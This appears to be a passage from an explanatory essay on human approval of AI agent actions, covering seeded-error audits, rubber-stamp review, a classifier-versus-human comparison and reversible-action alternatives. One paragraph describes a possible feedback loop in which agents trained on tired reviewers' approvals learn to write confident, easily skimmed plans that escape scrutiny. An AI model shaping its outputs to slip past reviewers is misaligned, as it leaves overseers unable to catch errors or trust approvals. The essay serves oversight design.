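Seeded errors are more directly dangerous because reviewers will miss some. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text that testers saw, so the dangerous command never ran when they approved it. Auditors can do the same or use a copy of the database. If an error must appear in live work, a second control should block the action after approval, and someone should keep a list of the errors and remove each one the same day. Even a blocked refund can cause trouble if a colleague has already told the customer about it.

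*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regularly exposing reviewers to seeded faults because this keeps them in the habit of checking. That is a good reason to continue seeded-fault tests, but it also means that a team being tested may be more alert than it was before.

If the audit results are bad, the organisation may be at fault rather than the people who clicked "approve". Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people whom an organisation leaves to take responsibility for failures that others caused. They argue that whoever deploys an agent should not assign oversight without the time, training, authority and expertise it requires.

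A simple calculation can prevent much of the unfair blame placed on reviewers. If a competent person needs 40 seconds to understand a typical request and receives 300 a day, reading them all takes three hours and twenty minutes. If the employer allows one hour, the reviewer has 12 seconds per request. Reviewers have to rubber-stamp on that schedule, and warning them about carelessness won't give them more time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and recommends checking afterward whether reviewers could have changed the outcome at all.

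### What organisations can change

Mitchell and colleagues offer the fullest list of remedies. They mainly argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities it requires. People who hand over their work get less practice at it, and they become less attentive during long stretches of routine approval. Training alone therefore won't maintain reviewers' skill and attention if the job stays the same.

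Some of their remedies prompt people to think at particular moments. Before the agent takes a serious action, the software might show the question "What evidence would change your mind?" or require a specific check. Others save attention for the decisions that need it, for instance by having software verify simple properties or by grouping related changes so that a person can judge them together. The rest concern the job itself. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also stop rewarding volume of output and choose overseers who don't benefit from the approval.

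In Tom's shop, the last suggestion would mean that someone else approves the deletion, because Tom wants the table to be fast and the deletion would make it fast. A small shop may not have anyone else, but it could still reserve deletions for the morning and ask Tom, before he sees the agent's command, to name the customers who must stay.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper. It takes its remedies from earlier research on automation and on how people use computers, adds a few of its own, and doesn't test the combination on people who oversee agents. It also concedes that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance. So an organisation should repeat the seeded-error test after a change to see whether people catch more errors.

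Developers also have a reason to fix rubber-stamp oversight. They often treat approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired reviewers would then teach agents to write confident, easily skimmed plans that such reviewers don't question. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and haven't shown that it happens, but it is still sensible to check approvals against an independent measure of oversight before using them for training.

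### When to remove the approval step

A rubber-stamp approval step takes time, and it may also lead managers to skip other safeguards because they believe a person is checking. That person may then take the blame when something gets through. But a step with a 14% catch rate still prevents one bad outcome in seven, so removing it without replacing it would make things worse.

An auditor can measure what human review adds by comparing the other safeguards alone with the same safeguards plus the human. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers blocked 143, but the classifier had allowed only six of those. Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). For commands like those, human review added almost nothing, and people could have spent the time on something else.

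The result doesn't apply to every approval. The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and it can't detect that a shop owes somebody a refund unless it has access to that information. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production systems. Where the law requires a person to be meaningfully involved, an employer who removes the approval step has to provide the safeguards for automated decisions instead.

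Often the best replacement for rubber-stamp approvals is fewer, better questions. Most of the 15 systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask about single commands or calls, but some use other arrangements. Codex can let an agent act freely inside a closed-off workspace and interrupt the user only when it tries to reach outside. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished changes. Users can comment on the plan when they review it, and those comments would also give an auditor more to examine than a record of a click.

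Making actions reversible can be better still. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Tom's shop could drop the prompt for deletions and have the agent move old customers' records to a holding table for 30 days and send Anneke a list of any open refunds. The records would still be there when she looked the next morning.
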